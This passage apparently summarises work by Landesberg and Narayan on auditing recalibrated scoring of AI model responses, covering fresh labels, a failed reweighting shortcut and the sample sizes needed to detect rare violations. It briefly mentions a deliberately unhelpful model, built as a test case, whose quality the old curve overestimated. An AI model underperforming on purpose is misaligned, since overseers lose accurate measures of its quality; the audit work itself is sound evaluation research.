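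Landesberg and Narayan also require new labels in each new setting. Their audit checks whether the average difference between label and recalibrated score is still zero. If it isn't, the team has to recalibrate or stop reporting absolute levels. The audit detected a deliberately unhelpful model whose quality the old curve overestimated by 0.31. They also tried to avoid generating new responses by reweighting an old model's responses to represent those of a new model. Reweighting ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, even though the usual check on the weights found no problem, because the old model had rarely produced responses typical of the new one. Reweighting also can't reveal a new type of violation that is missing from the old data.

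The audit also needs a large sample when violations are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling from 1% to 2% in the example, a team would need about 1,700 new random labels, about 34 of which would be violations. An audit with 250 labels would usually miss the doubling.
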